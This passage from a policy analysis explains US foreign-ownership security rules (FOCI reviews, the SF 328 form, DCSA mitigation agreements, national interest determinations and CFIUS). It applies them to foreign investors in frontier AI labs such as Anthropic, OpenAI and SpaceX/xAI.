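
A lab researcher's ordinary paper on training methods would usually fall outside this duty if it drew on nothing from the classified work. A blog post about how intelligence agencies use AI would be more likely to fall under it. A researcher who spent one year on an intelligence contract and then moved to a university could still need government approval decades later to publish such a blog post.

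## How does the government limit a foreign owner's influence over a cleared company?

A lab can be ineligible for a facility clearance because of its foreign owners, even if every engineer on the classified project is cleared. A foreign shareholder could do damage without seeing any classified documents, for example by replacing the security staff or cutting a classified project's funding. The government therefore limits a foreign owner's influence over company decisions as well as its access to classified information. How far the limits go depends mostly on whether the owner has a right to a board seat and whether it controls the company.

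### The FOCI test

Under 32 CFR 117.11, a foreign interest can gain the power that puts a company under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) through shares, through a contract, or by influencing the choice of even one director.

Private investors are also covered, although one line of that section refers to a "foreign government" exercising the power. In the same place, the parallel rule for government agencies, eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, uses "foreign interest", a term that includes private companies and individuals.

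DCSA weighs eight factors together, including the stake itself, any foreign government ownership, any record of espionage or unauthorised technology transfer, and the sensitivity of the information. The factors also include how well the company has complied with American laws, regulations and contracts, whether the United States has security agreements with the owner's country, and anything else that shows foreigners could control or influence the company.

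DCSA weighs the factors together, so a small stake can cause more concern than a large one. DCSA might worry less about a Canadian pension fund that owns 15% of a lab with one Secret contract than about an investor that owns 6% and has ties to the Chinese state, especially if the lab handles intelligence data. A foreign company can't avoid the review by investing through an American subsidiary, since DCSA considers the whole chain of parent companies. A company that disputes DCSA's finding can appeal.

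### What the company has to disclose

DCSA gets much of its evidence from the SF 328, the Department of Defense's nine-question *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025).

| Question | When the company must answer "yes" |
|---|---|
| 1. Foreign owners | A foreigner owns 5% or more of any class of shares, or of the capital committed |
| 2. Holdings abroad | The company owns 10% or more of a foreign business |
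| 3. Foreign managers | Any foreigner sits on the board or holds a management position |
| 4. Foreign power over the company | Any foreigner can control appointments or decisions, even if they have never done so |
| 5. Contracts and agreements | Any with a foreigner |
| 6. Debts and obligations | Any to a foreigner |
| 7. Income | 5% or more came from one foreign source last year, or 15% or more from all foreign sources together |
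| 8. Shared managers | Any manager also holds a position with a foreigner, or acts as their consultant or representative |
| 9. Anything else | Any other sign that a foreigner could gain access to government information or harm government contracts |

GSA's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026) lists a newer revision of the form, from February 2026. The revision keeps the nine questions and the 5% and 15% thresholds, according to *FOCI and the SF-328*, a guide on ClearedJobs.Net. According to the guide, a "yes" leads DCSA to assess the risk and decide whether the company needs to address it, but doesn't disqualify the company.

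A frontier lab would probably have to answer "yes" to most of the questions. The threshold for combined foreign income used to be 30%, as a lawyer explained on Holland & Knight's security-clearance podcast, *Are We All Clear?* (2025). At 15%, it would cover many companies that sell software subscriptions around the world.

The ownership threshold applies to each class of shares, so a foreign investor can reach it with a small stake in the whole company. If a lab creates a new class in every funding round, a foreign fund could own 10% of one class but only 2% of the company. A company that answers "yes" must also identify foreign investors from the same country, or with ties to each other, who together hold 5% or more.

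The question about contracts has no minimum. The instructions list visa sponsorships, resellers, academic partnerships and agreements to share technology as examples of arrangements to report. A lab that has sponsored even one foreign researcher's visa therefore can't answer "no". It must make reasonable efforts to know whom it deals with, but it doesn't have to ask every customer whether they are foreign. If it has many foreign contracts that are unrelated to defence or nuclear work and make up less than 5% of its gross income, it can report totals by country. It must still name every foreign supplier it uses for government work, and any foreigner who provides a service such as recruitment, accounting or IT.

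A company with a foreign loan must describe the collateral, any right to convert the debt into shares, and any term that would let an outsider take over its operations. A loan from an American bank counts as foreign if a foreign company owns or controls the bank. These rules could matter a lot for labs that borrow heavily to build data centres.

The form's estimated average completion time is 100 minutes. This is far too low for a large lab, given the warning from industry that the question about contracts can take months. A company has good reason to be careful, because knowingly making a false statement on the form is a crime.

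If the foreign influence comes from a debt, a contract or income, the company may be able to remove it by repaying the loan, ending the contract or finding more American customers. It could also show that it would survive without the foreign money, or move the classified work into a separate part of the company. Ownership is harder to undo, and DCSA has five main instruments for limiting a foreign owner's influence.

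### The five instruments

The government uses measures that range from requiring a promise by the company's board to making the owner give up its shares. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* provides sample texts for each, but the agency adapts the terms to each company.

DCSA may accept a **board resolution** if the foreign owner has too few votes to elect a director and has no other right to a board seat. DCSA gives the example of a British citizen who owns 10% of a company's voting stock. In the resolution, the board identifies the shareholder and the shares, and certifies that the shareholder doesn't need classified information and can be kept from it. The board also promises not to give the shareholder's representatives a position that would let them affect classified work. It certifies to DCSA every year that the resolution still works.

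The board's membership doesn't change. The owner keeps its shares and votes, and the regulation sets no special limit on the classified material the company can access.

A **security control agreement** is for a foreign owner that has a right to a board seat but doesn't effectively control the company. DCSA's example is a Danish corporation with 25% of the voting stock. The owner's representative, known as an inside director, can sit on the board and take part in business decisions without seeing classified information. The company must add at least one outside director, a cleared US citizen with no ties to the owner. The company can still access every level and type of classified information.

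DCSA uses a **special security agreement** when a foreign owner effectively controls the company. *DCSA Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence Update* (Kitzman, 2023) lists majority ownership and effective control as alternatives, so an owner might have effective control with less than half the shares. The board usually has three outside directors, one or two cleared officers of the company, and one or two inside directors who represent the owner. The outside directors must outnumber the inside directors.

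The owner keeps a direct say in running the business, but it can't have a majority on the board, and the outside directors monitor its decisions. The company can do Secret work, but because the owner has this say, it may need a further approval, called a "national interest determination", for Top Secret and other especially sensitive information.

**Proxy agreement.** The owner keeps its shares but hands its votes to three cleared US citizens whom the government has approved. These proxy holders join the board, and only they can elect its other members. The owner has no directors of its own. The agreement may still require its consent for five kinds of decision:

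- selling the company's assets or a substantial part of them
- pledging or mortgaging its assets or shares
- merging or reorganising the company
- dissolving it
- filing for bankruptcy

The owner keeps the financial benefit of its shares but few other rights. It can talk to the proxy holders within the terms of the proxy agreement, but they don't have to follow its wishes. In return, the company can access all classified information without a national interest determination.

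The company must also be able to operate as a viable business without the owner. This requirement could be a serious obstacle for a frontier lab. If its foreign owner pays for the next training run or supplies most of its chips, DCSA might reasonably doubt that the lab is independent, no matter who votes the shares.

A **voting trust** works almost exactly like a proxy agreement. It is more severe mainly because the owner transfers legal title to its shares to the trustees. The trustees have the same powers on the board as proxy holders, the owner can keep a say over the same five decisions, and the company has the same access to classified information.

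A foreign majority owner can therefore either keep its say in running the company and accept limits on the company's classified work, or give up that say and let the company compete for any contract. DCSA can also combine the instruments, for example by putting only the most sensitive part of a company under a proxy agreement.

In exceptional cases, a company that can't or won't accept any of these measures can get a limited clearance for a single contract. The owner's country normally needs an industrial security agreement with the United States, although DCSA can make an exception if the need is compelling. A limited clearance can't cover the most sensitive information if a foreign government owns or controls the company.

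### Keeping the owner at a distance

A signed agreement would achieve little if people close to the owner enforced it. Outside directors, proxy holders and trustees must be US citizens who live in the United States and hold clearances at the company's level. New appointees can't have previously been involved with the company, its affiliates or the foreign owner, which probably rules out a lab's existing independent directors and former employees. DCSA also considers how many other boards a candidate sits on. Outside directors are difficult to remove once appointed, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation*.

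Every instrument except the board resolution also requires a permanent board committee called the government security committee. Its members are the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, and any cleared company officers on the board. They make sure the company follows the security rules and investigates violations. The facility security officer works under the committee's authority, and management can't appoint or replace that officer without the chair's consent.

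Under the two agreements that let the owner keep a director, the committee oversees export-controlled information as well as classified information. A Department of Defense manual also directs officials to use FOCI procedures to protect export-controlled information from foreign interests. An inside director at an AI lab might therefore have no access to the lab's most valuable unclassified technology, if export law controls it.

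The company may also need several detailed plans, and DCSA doesn't treat the arrangement as final until it has approved the ones it requires:

- An electronic communications plan separates the company's networks from the owner's. It includes a diagram of which networks they share, and covers firewalls, email servers, remote administration and monitoring.
- An affiliated operations plan covers services that the company and the owner provide to each other, whether directly or through a third party.
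- A facilities location plan shows how far the company is from the owner's offices. The two generally can't share an address.
- A technology control plan keeps employees and visitors who aren't US citizens away from information they have no authorisation to see.

For an AI lab, the affiliated operations plan could be the most important of these. If a foreign owner also ran data centres for the lab, the plan would have to cover who could access the servers, who could see the lab's data, and what would happen if the owner cut off the service. The plan would also apply if the owner used the lab's models in its own products.

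Under a special security agreement, the government security committee decides how much notice the owner must give before a routine business visit. Proxy agreements and voting trusts have no category for routine visits, but the committee still decides how much notice a visit requires.

DCSA meets with the committee at least once a year to discuss whether the arrangement is working. The committee's chair also sends DCSA an annual report, which must describe every breach of the agreement, including accidental ones, and any upcoming changes to the company's ownership or leadership. The main agreements expire after five years, so the company must renew them if the foreign owner remains.

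DCSA has few staff to carry out these checks. GAO counted 479 people in its industrial security mission in fiscal 2025, for more than 12,500 facilities. In 2023 DCSA estimated that it had the resources to oversee only 25% to 30% of cleared industry. Threat analysis also looks understaffed. DCSA's *Section 847 Expanding FOCI* (2024) shows ten counterintelligence analysts reviewing more than 200 companies with foreign ties each year, and CODSIA (2026), a council of defence industry associations, doubts that the agency could cope if the Pentagon extended such reviews to unclassified contracts. A company that ignored part of its agreement might therefore go undetected for some time.

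### National interest determinations

A company under a special security agreement normally needs extra approval to see five types of "proscribed information": Top Secret information, sensitive compartmented information, special access programs, communications security information, and Restricted Data about nuclear weapons. To give this approval, the government must decide that the company's access is consistent with national security.

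Under the current regulation, DCSA makes that determination, although an older account on its website assigns it to the agency that awards the contract. For three of the five types of information, another agency must also agree: the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for compartmented information, the Department of Energy for nuclear data, and the National Security Agency for communications security. These agencies are supposed to answer within 30 days, but they can ask for more information and take longer. If one refuses, the company can't see that agency's type of information, but it may still get access to the others.

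The determination can cover a single contract, a project or a whole programme. The company doesn't need a new one to renew a contract on the same terms, but the government can reconsider it if the foreign ownership changes or the company's security record becomes unsatisfactory.

Companies have long disliked the national interest determination process. When ISOO, the federal office that oversees industrial security policy, proposed revisions in 2017, most of the comments were about these determinations, and commenters strongly recommended abolishing them. The government kept them, but Congress then made an exception, which is reproduced in Wifcon's *Removal of National Interest Determination Requirements for Certain Entities*. Since October 2020, companies with owners from a few close allies have not needed a determination for work under a special security agreement.

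The exception depends on membership of the National Technology and Industrial Base, a legal grouping of countries whose defence industries the United States wants to integrate with its own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the members are the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. A lab controlled by a Saudi, Emirati or Qatari investor would therefore not qualify for the exception, nor would one with a French, German or Japanese parent. Congress has told the Pentagon to study whether to add Israel.

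The Department of the Air Force's *DAFH16-1406* (2023), a handbook for officials who request these determinations, limits the exemption to companies whose ultimate and intermediate parents all belong to the grouping. An American subsidiary that a British group owned through a Luxembourg holding company would therefore seem not to qualify. The exemption also doesn't entitle the owner to see the information. Even a favourable determination gives access only to the American company, and doesn't authorise anyone to disclose the information to a foreign company or government.

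A stricter rule applies when a foreign government controls the company. The U.S. Code's *Award of certain contracts to entities controlled by a foreign government* bars the Pentagon and the Department of Energy from awarding such a company a contract under a national security program if the work requires proscribed information. The secretary of the department can waive the ban if that is essential to national security. Under the regulation for agencies, a proxy agreement or voting trust can also cancel out a foreign government's control. A lab whose controlling owner is a sovereign wealth fund would probably need a proxy agreement, a voting trust or a waiver to do Top Secret work.

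### One investor, three stakes

Suppose a private French investment firm buys a stake in an American lab that wants a Top Secret contract. The lab has no other foreign investors or major foreign ties, and DCSA has no particular concerns about the firm.

With a 4% stake and no board seat or special rights, the firm probably can't influence the lab in any way that matters. The lab can answer "no" to the ownership question, as long as the firm owns less than 5% of each class of shares. The lab may still have to report its investment agreement with the firm under the question about contracts. DCSA would probably require nothing, or at most a board resolution.

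If a foreign firm owns 12% of an AI lab and has a board seat, the lab has to disclose the stake, and also the firm's representative if that person is a foreigner. The likely result is a security control agreement. The representative could stay on the board and vote on budgets and products, but the lab would need a cleared outside director, a government security committee and supporting plans. The lab could still take a Top Secret contract.

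How strictly the government limits the foreign firm's influence depends mostly on the firm's board seat. If the firm gave up the seat but kept all its shares, a board resolution might be enough. A lab that expects to want classified work could avoid a lot of trouble by refusing board seats to foreign investors from the start, when it has less to renegotiate.

With a 55% stake, the French firm controls the lab. Under a special security agreement, it could have one or two directors on the lab's board, but outside directors would outnumber them. The lab would then need a national interest determination for the Top Secret contract, because France isn't in the exempt group. If the firm were British and had only British or American parent companies, the lab wouldn't need one. Under a proxy agreement, the French firm would lose its directors and nearly all its votes, but the lab wouldn't need a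 determination.

If the lab already had its clearance when the firm offered to buy the majority, it would have to tell DCSA as soon as negotiations began and send a plan for limiting the firm's influence. DCSA can let the clearance continue while the two sides negotiate in good faith, as long as no classified information seems to be at risk. It can also suspend the lab's eligibility until the measures are ready.

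CFIUS would probably review the same purchase in parallel with DCSA, but on its own timetable. If DCSA and the lab couldn't agree on the main terms, DCSA could recommend a full CFIUS investigation. Even if CFIUS approved the purchase, DCSA would still have to decide on the lab's clearance.

### A British company inside the American defence industry

BAE Systems, Inc. is the best-known foreign-owned company that does sensitive American defence work. It is the American subsidiary of BAE Systems plc, Britain's largest defence company, and operates under a special security agreement. It makes the Bradley fighting vehicle for the US Army and electronic warfare equipment for the F-35 fighter.

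The British parent receives the American business's profits, but Mike Turner, then the parent's chief executive, said in 2006 that he and other British leaders could see its financial results but not many of its technologies, products and programmes. Chief executives rarely know so little about a large part of their company, and some investors in AI labs would presumably find such limits hard to accept.

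BAE's long record of American contracts is fairly good evidence that a foreign-owned company can do very sensitive work. It is weaker evidence that the agreements stop leaks, because a successful leak might never become public. GAO's figures don't resolve that question either, because GAO sorts security violations by type and not by the contractor's ownership.

The costs are also hard to measure. A company under a special security agreement pays for outside directors, separate networks and extra compliance staff, and loses some of the savings multinationals get from sharing services. Any large defence contractor would have some of these costs, so even the company might struggle to say how much foreign ownership adds.

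BAE has two advantages that many foreign-owned AI labs would lack. Its parent is based in Britain, one of the closest American allies, and its American factories can build American weapons without much British help. A lab that trains one model for all its customers would find it harder to separate its classified work from the business its foreign owner helps run.

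## How would the Gulf and other foreign stakes in leading labs be treated?

No leading AI lab is wholly owned by a foreign company, as BAE Systems' American business is. The foreign investors in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (which merged into SpaceX in February 2026) are mostly sovereign wealth funds and technology companies with minority stakes, and they don't choose the directors. DCSA would probably require little on account of these stakes alone. It would have more reason to worry about an investor that also runs a lab's data centres, is a major customer or might fund its next model.

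DCSA doesn't publish its findings on individual companies, so the last column of this table is an inference from the rules.

| Lab | Foreign investors | Stake and votes | Likely FOCI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | GIC and Temasek (Singapore), Qatar Investment Authority, MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Probably under 5% each; can't elect a director | Nothing, or a board resolution |
| Anthropic | TSMC Partners (Taiwan) | About 1% at most; no general vote | Nothing |
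| OpenAI | SoftBank (Japan) | About 11% at the end of 2025; OpenAI's non-profit appoints the board | A board resolution, or a security control agreement if SoftBank gains a board seat |
| OpenAI | MGX | A minority stake; same rules on the board | Nothing, or a board resolution |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Qatar Investment Authority, MGX, Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Minority stakes; Elon Musk controls the vote | Nothing, or a board resolution |
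| SpaceX | Reported Chinese investors | Unknown | An inquiry into who they are and what they can see |

### Anthropic

Several foreign governments own part of Anthropic through their investment funds. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) bought shares in September 2025, in February 2026 and again in the $65 billion Series H round, according to Zawya. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, made a significant investment in September 2025, led the February round with the American firm Coatue (GIC, 2026) and then co-led Series H. Its Series H announcement (GIC, 2026) lists other significant investors, including Temasek, also owned by the Singaporean state; MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that specialises in AI; and NTTVC, a venture fund linked to the Japanese telecoms group NTT.

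The prices of these rounds put a rough limit on each stake. Anthropic raised $13 billion at a $183 billion valuation in September 2025, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, so it sold about 7% of the company. It sold about 8% in February and 7% in Series H. An investor that took a tenth of each round would now own a little under 2%, and would have needed roughly a fifth of each to reach 5% of the ordinary voting shares.

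That seems very unlikely for QIA, which led none of the rounds. It is a little more plausible for Singapore, because the SF 328 asks about foreign investors from the same country who together hold 5% or more, and GIC and Temasek have the same ultimate owner. Before Anthropic's stock listing, a fund could also have reached 5% of a single series of shares quite easily, which would have cost $1.5 billion in the February round.

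The shares carry little voting power in any case. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share that belongs to a company of the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. The ordinary Class A shares carry the other 49.9%, so a fund with 5% of them would have about 2.5% of the general vote.

Even that vote elects only three of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects the other four. A foreign fund could buy every Class A share on the market and still be unable to elect a director if the founders voted against it.

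These facts suggest that each fund's stake would require at most a board resolution, the mildest of DCSA's instruments. DCSA counts state ownership against the funds, but it matters much less if the foreign government can't direct anything.

Anthropic's largest outside shareholders are American. Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4% when the company listed in November 2026, all in Class N shares without a general vote, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). TSMC Partners, an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, bought Class N shares in a concurrent $26 billion private sale. Google, AMD and Broadcom took about $13.5 billion of that sale, and TSMC shared the rest with Nvidia, Microsoft and Micron, so its purchase can't have been much more than 1% of the company.

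Class N shares generally become voting shares when their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer. If Amazon sold its whole stake to a Gulf fund, the fund would get roughly 8% or 9% of the general vote. The fund still couldn't elect a director, but Anthropic would have to disclose the stake, and DCSA would almost certainly want at least a board resolution.

### The Trust and the founders

The FOCI test covers anyone foreign who can influence the choice of even one director, whether or not they own shares. At Anthropic, the citizenship of the trustees and founders therefore matters more than that of most investors.

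The Trust has five positions, and existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote. One position was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. If one of the four sitting trustees were not a US citizen or national, a foreign interest would have a quarter of the votes on who fills a majority of the board's seats. Anthropic would probably have to disclose this on the SF 328. DCSA could then ask the trustee to stay out of decisions about the classified business, or ask the Trust to choose someone else. A foreign co-founder would raise a similar problem, although one of seven founders would presumably have less power than a trustee.

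In other ways, the Trust makes a foreign takeover harder. An investor can't get a seat on the Trust by buying shares, and trustees with no financial stake have less reason to please a shareholder who wants a higher price. But DCSA would have to confirm that the trustees were independent of foreign interests and check again whenever they changed, since their terms last only a year.

The balance of power between the founders and the Trust could also shift. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if Anthropic's employees side with them, and that the Trust will run the company once enough founders leave. A review that found the founders in charge in 2026 might be out of date a few years later, even if no foreign investor had bought shares in the meantime.

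Anthropic told a court in March 2026 that it had a facility clearance, so DCSA had presumably already considered its Qatari and Singaporean investors. The Series H round, the founders' special share and the listing all came later. If these significantly changed foreign influence over the company, Anthropic would have had to report it, although the founders' share should have made its position safer.

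### OpenAI

SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, has the largest known foreign stake in any of the three labs. It said it owned about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025, and it agreed in February 2026 to invest another $30 billion. MGX has been an investor in OpenAI since October 2024.

OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the company that runs the business, so SoftBank can't elect one with its votes. If SoftBank also has no contractual right to a seat, a board resolution would probably be enough to address its shareholding. The British shareholder in DCSA's example of a board resolution owned 10%. If OpenAI gave SoftBank a seat to secure more funding, DCSA would probably require a security control agreement.

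SoftBank is also more than a shareholder, which makes this the hardest of the ordinary cases. It took financial responsibility for Stargate, the venture OpenAI announced in January 2025 to build data centres in the United States, and SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, became the venture's chairman. SoftBank also promised to spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products. If it does, OpenAI may well get more than 5% of its income from a single foreign source, which would require another "yes" on the SF 328.

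DCSA might therefore ask OpenAI to show that it could continue its classified work if SoftBank withdrew. Japan is a close American ally, and SoftBank has accepted US government conditions before. When it bought the phone company Sprint in 2013, it agreed to let the government approve one of Sprint's directors.

In June 2026, OpenAI said that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for a stock listing, according to AllMind. A public prospectus would show OpenAI's main shareholders and any special rights they have.

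### SpaceX and xAI

The merger put a frontier lab inside a company that already did classified work, and made xAI's foreign investors shareholders in a major defence contractor. QIA and MGX joined xAI's $20 billion round in January 2026. Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, invested $3 billion just before the merger. The deal reportedly valued the combined business at $1.25 trillion, so Humain's stake came to about a quarter of 1%.

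SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed in June 2026, estimated that Musk would hold about 82.4% of the vote after the company's public offering. Most of his votes come from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and whose holders elect a majority of the board. While he keeps that control, no Gulf fund can choose a director or block a decision at SpaceX by voting its shares.

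This protects SpaceX from its foreign shareholders, but it makes Musk's own foreign ties matter more. A foreign government that wanted to influence SpaceX would get further by pressuring Musk, for example through Tesla's business in China, than by buying shares. A FOCI review can consider this risk, because the test covers indirect power and the SF 328 includes a question about whether any manager also holds a position with a foreign company. But none of DCSA's five instruments was designed to limit an American who controls the company and has business interests abroad.

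The reported Chinese investors are a more serious problem than the Gulf ones. Three days after the merger, Democratic Senators Warren and Kim (2026) asked the Pentagon for an immediate FOCI review of SpaceX. Their letter cites reports by ProPublica and the Financial Times that Chinese investors had bought into the company through funds in the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands. It also cites court testimony that some appeared directly on SpaceX's list of shareholders. In 2021, SpaceX cancelled a $50 million investment by the Chinese-owned LEO Group after the deal became public.

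The senators acknowledged that no public information showed how much of SpaceX these investors owned or whether they had any influence over it. Because Musk controls the company, the investors almost certainly don't have enough votes to direct it. The stronger concern is that a private company's investors may learn about its contracts or suppliers, and the senators asked the Pentagon in their letter whether that had happened.

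Secrecy also makes the usual remedy, a board resolution, unworkable, because the board can't name a shareholder hidden behind two offshore funds. For the same reason, SpaceX might not know if several small investors from one country together owned 5%.

If the Pentagon found that Chinese investors had access to confidential information, SpaceX's simplest remedy would be to cut off that access or arrange for someone else to buy their shares. Such small stakes would hardly justify a long negotiation over mitigation.

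### What a stock listing changes

A lab has less control over who owns it once it is publicly listed. Anthropic could turn down a foreign fund when it was private, but it can't stop one from buying shares on the Nasdaq. At the offer price, 5% of its Class A shares would have cost less than $40 billion, which the Qatar Investment Authority could afford, since it manages more than $580 billion.

A listed lab would probably find out if a foreign investor held more than 5% of its voting shares, because American securities law requires most investors to report holdings above that level. It might never learn the names of smaller foreign shareholders. DCSA already accepts this at the large listed defence contractors, all of which have foreign shareholders.

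In other respects, a listing makes foreign money easier to accept. Private investors often negotiate access to financial information or a seat as a board observer, and those rights usually end when a company lists. After that, the company can't give a favoured shareholder important information that it withholds from the market. A listing also normally replaces many series of preferred shares with one or two classes of ordinary shares, so fewer small investors reach 5% of any class.

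A stock-market listing wouldn't help a lab whose founders then sold their control. At Anthropic and SpaceX, the favourable result depends on special voting rights, which American founders could give up or lose. Without those rights, a 10% shareholder in a company with many small investors might have real influence over who joined the board.

### Influence without shares

Anthropic's American suppliers show how a company can gain influence over a lab by means other than votes. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it financing to help pay for that equipment, and has owned about $1 billion of its shares since November. Zinner points out that such contracts determine when Anthropic can draw money and what happens if it doesn't pay, although he found no sign that any supplier had used them to pressure the company. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warns investors that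 its cloud providers may learn things about its operations that help them compete with it.

If a Gulf company had the same rights, the lab would have to report them on the SF 328, and DCSA would have to decide whether they amounted to influence. Some Gulf companies already have roles of this kind. In May 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle are to operate it. In November 2025, xAI announced plans with Humain for a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia.

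Such a site gives its owner more influence the harder it would be for the lab to do without it. A lab that runs 2% of its computing in Abu Dhabi can move the work elsewhere if relations sour, but one that runs 30% there would have to think hard before refusing the owner's requests. The owner might also get close to the machines that hold the model weights, which raises a separate question under export law.

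The US government also has influence over Gulf governments, because Gulf data centres need American chips and the Commerce Department decides whether they can have them. In November 2025, it authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. A Gulf government that misused its position at an American lab would risk losing future supplies.

Foreign loans deserve more attention than they usually get. If a lab runs short of cash, a shareholder with 3% can do very little, but a lender may be able to seize data centres, demand early repayment or convert its debt into shares. Large customers matter too, because a lab may be reluctant to offend a foreign government that provides a tenth of its revenue.

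For a cleared lab, the remedies would usually be practical, such as keeping classified work on American servers that the foreign company doesn't run, limiting how much of its computing depends on one foreign site, and refusing loans that let a foreign lender take over operations. If the Gulf company were only a landlord, with no shares or board seat, DCSA would probably ask for changes to the contract rather than a board resolution, because board resolutions mainly address shareholders.

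### Is Gulf money harmless?

Critics of Gulf investment worry most about China. G42 and Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, founded MGX. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, chairs both MGX and G42. In January 2024, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42's links to Chinese companies and the Chinese military. G42 denied having links to the Chinese military. It said it had sold its Chinese investments and was removing Chinese equipment from its systems. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April.

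On this view, the danger is that secrets or technology reach Abu Dhabi through a legitimate partnership and then pass to Beijing. The Emirates trade heavily with China and have good reason to stay friendly with both China and the United States. Outsiders would also find it hard to verify a promise to cut commercial ties, especially if the same person oversees a country's intelligence services and its investments in AI.

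Defenders of Gulf capital reply that a passive shareholder doesn't get any technology. A fund with 1% of Anthropic can't read the lab's code, download its weights or tell it what to build. If American labs refused the money, the Gulf states could invest more of it in Chinese ones. Taking the money may also draw the Gulf states closer to the United States, since they would lose a lot if their American investments failed.

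The defenders seem right about the Gulf funds' shares in Anthropic and SpaceX. The voting rules leave the funds with almost no formal power, and they would learn much more about a lab by hiring one of its senior engineers than by holding its shares. The influence they could gain from a lab's hope for more money is harder to dismiss. In a July 2025 memo to staff, which Wired obtained, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for accepting purely financial investment from the Gulf while continuing to oppose large AI training sites there. He admitted that the prospect of further investment could give the investors some soft power.

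Anthropic is now much less exposed to that pressure. It expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and the private sale, so it could do without any one fund. But its spending commitments total roughly $900 billion over many years, and it may well need outside capital again. A lab that can't borrow or raise money as easily would be in a weaker position, even if no foreign investor owned more than 1% of it.

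FOCI rules deal rather badly with influence that comes from a lab's hopes for future foreign investment. The catch-all question on the SF 328 could in theory cover those hopes, but few companies would think to report them, and DCSA would struggle to prove that they had affected a decision.

### What CFIUS would examine

CFIUS approaches the same investors deal by deal. When a stake is too small to give control of a lab with critical technology or sensitive personal data, the committee can review it if the investor gets one of the following:

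- access to important technical information that isn't public
- a board seat, an observer's seat or the right to nominate someone
- a say in major decisions about the technology or data, other than by voting its shares

A Gulf fund that buys 1% of a lab and accepts none of these rights would normally fall outside CFIUS's powers. This gives investors a strong reason to stay passive and probably explains why large funds agree to terms that seem to give them very little for their money.

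Gulf ownership doesn't by itself decide how CFIUS treats an investment, and sensitive technology seems to count for more than the size of the deal. In November 2023, Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration, acting through CFIUS, had forced Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by Saudi Arabia's state oil company, to sell its shares in Rain AI, a Californian company that designed AI chips. Rain was much smaller than a frontier lab, and Prosperity7 was only one of several investors. But in 2024 CFIUS allowed another Gulf investor, Mubadala, to buy a majority of Fortress, a large American investment firm.

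Qualifying investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt under CFIUS regulations from review of small stakes and from mandatory filing. These are the same four countries whose companies can avoid a national interest determination under FOCI rules. The Gulf states, Singapore and Japan aren't among them.

The Trump administration wants to extend faster treatment to more countries. In its America First Investment Policy of February 2025, it promised a fast track for investors from allied and partner countries if they kept their distance from America's adversaries. In May 2025 the Treasury announced that it would set up a portal to collect information from frequent investors before they filed. Gulf funds are obvious candidates because they invest often and the administration has courted their money. To meet the condition about adversaries, MGX would presumably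 have to show that G42 really had cut its Chinese ties.

A fast track at CFIUS wouldn't bind DCSA. CFIUS might approve MGX's purchase in a month because the fund had a good record, but DCSA could still ask a cleared lab for a board resolution and an explanation of its Abu Dhabi data centre. The policy also treats Chinese investment as a threat, which is why Warren and Kim asked the Pentagon to explain how the reported stakes in SpaceX could be consistent with it. They also asked the Pentagon and the Treasury to consider whether CFIUS should examine those stakes.

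### The Pentagon's plan for unclassified contracts

All the FOCI results above assume that a lab has or wants a facility clearance. A rule the Pentagon proposed on 7 May 2026 would remove that condition for many contracts worth more than $5 million. Its main legal basis is section 847 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020. Congress passed that law because foreign adversaries could use ownership of a contractor to reach sensitive but unclassified information.

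Under the procedure in the Federal Register text, a company files an SF 328 in DCSA's online system before bidding, with contact details for each beneficial owner (anyone who ultimately owns or controls the company). DCSA reviews the filing and advises the Pentagon office that wants the work done. If that office wants measures to reduce a risk, the company must agree to them when it wins the contract and carry them out within 90 days of winning it.

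The company's duties continue during the work. It has three business days to report a change in ownership that might bring it under FOCI, while cleared companies now have 30 days. Once DCSA tells the company there is a risk, the company has ten business days to start acting on the agency's recommendations. Because its shares trade constantly, a listed lab would need a very good system for noticing large foreign buyers.

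The proposal also sets a broader FOCI test for companies without a clearance. The ordinary test concerns only classified work, but a company without a clearance would be under FOCI if a foreign interest could direct its business in a way that might compromise "sensitive data, systems, or processes", or influence it in a way that might harm its work on the contract. For an AI lab, the sensitive data and systems could include the model weights, the Pentagon's prompts and the servers that process them, so a Gulf data centre might matter more under this rule than a Gulf shareholding.

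The Pentagon estimates that 37,740 companies could be affected, but the true number could easily be several thousand higher or lower. The Pentagon started with 3,774, the average number of companies that won awards above $5 million each year from fiscal 2022 to 2024, excluding purely commercial awards. It assumed two bidders per award and five subcontractors per winner, then multiplied the three numbers. This calculation includes five subcontractors for each losing bidder but leaves out the bidders themselves. It also counts subcontractors that work for several companies more than once.

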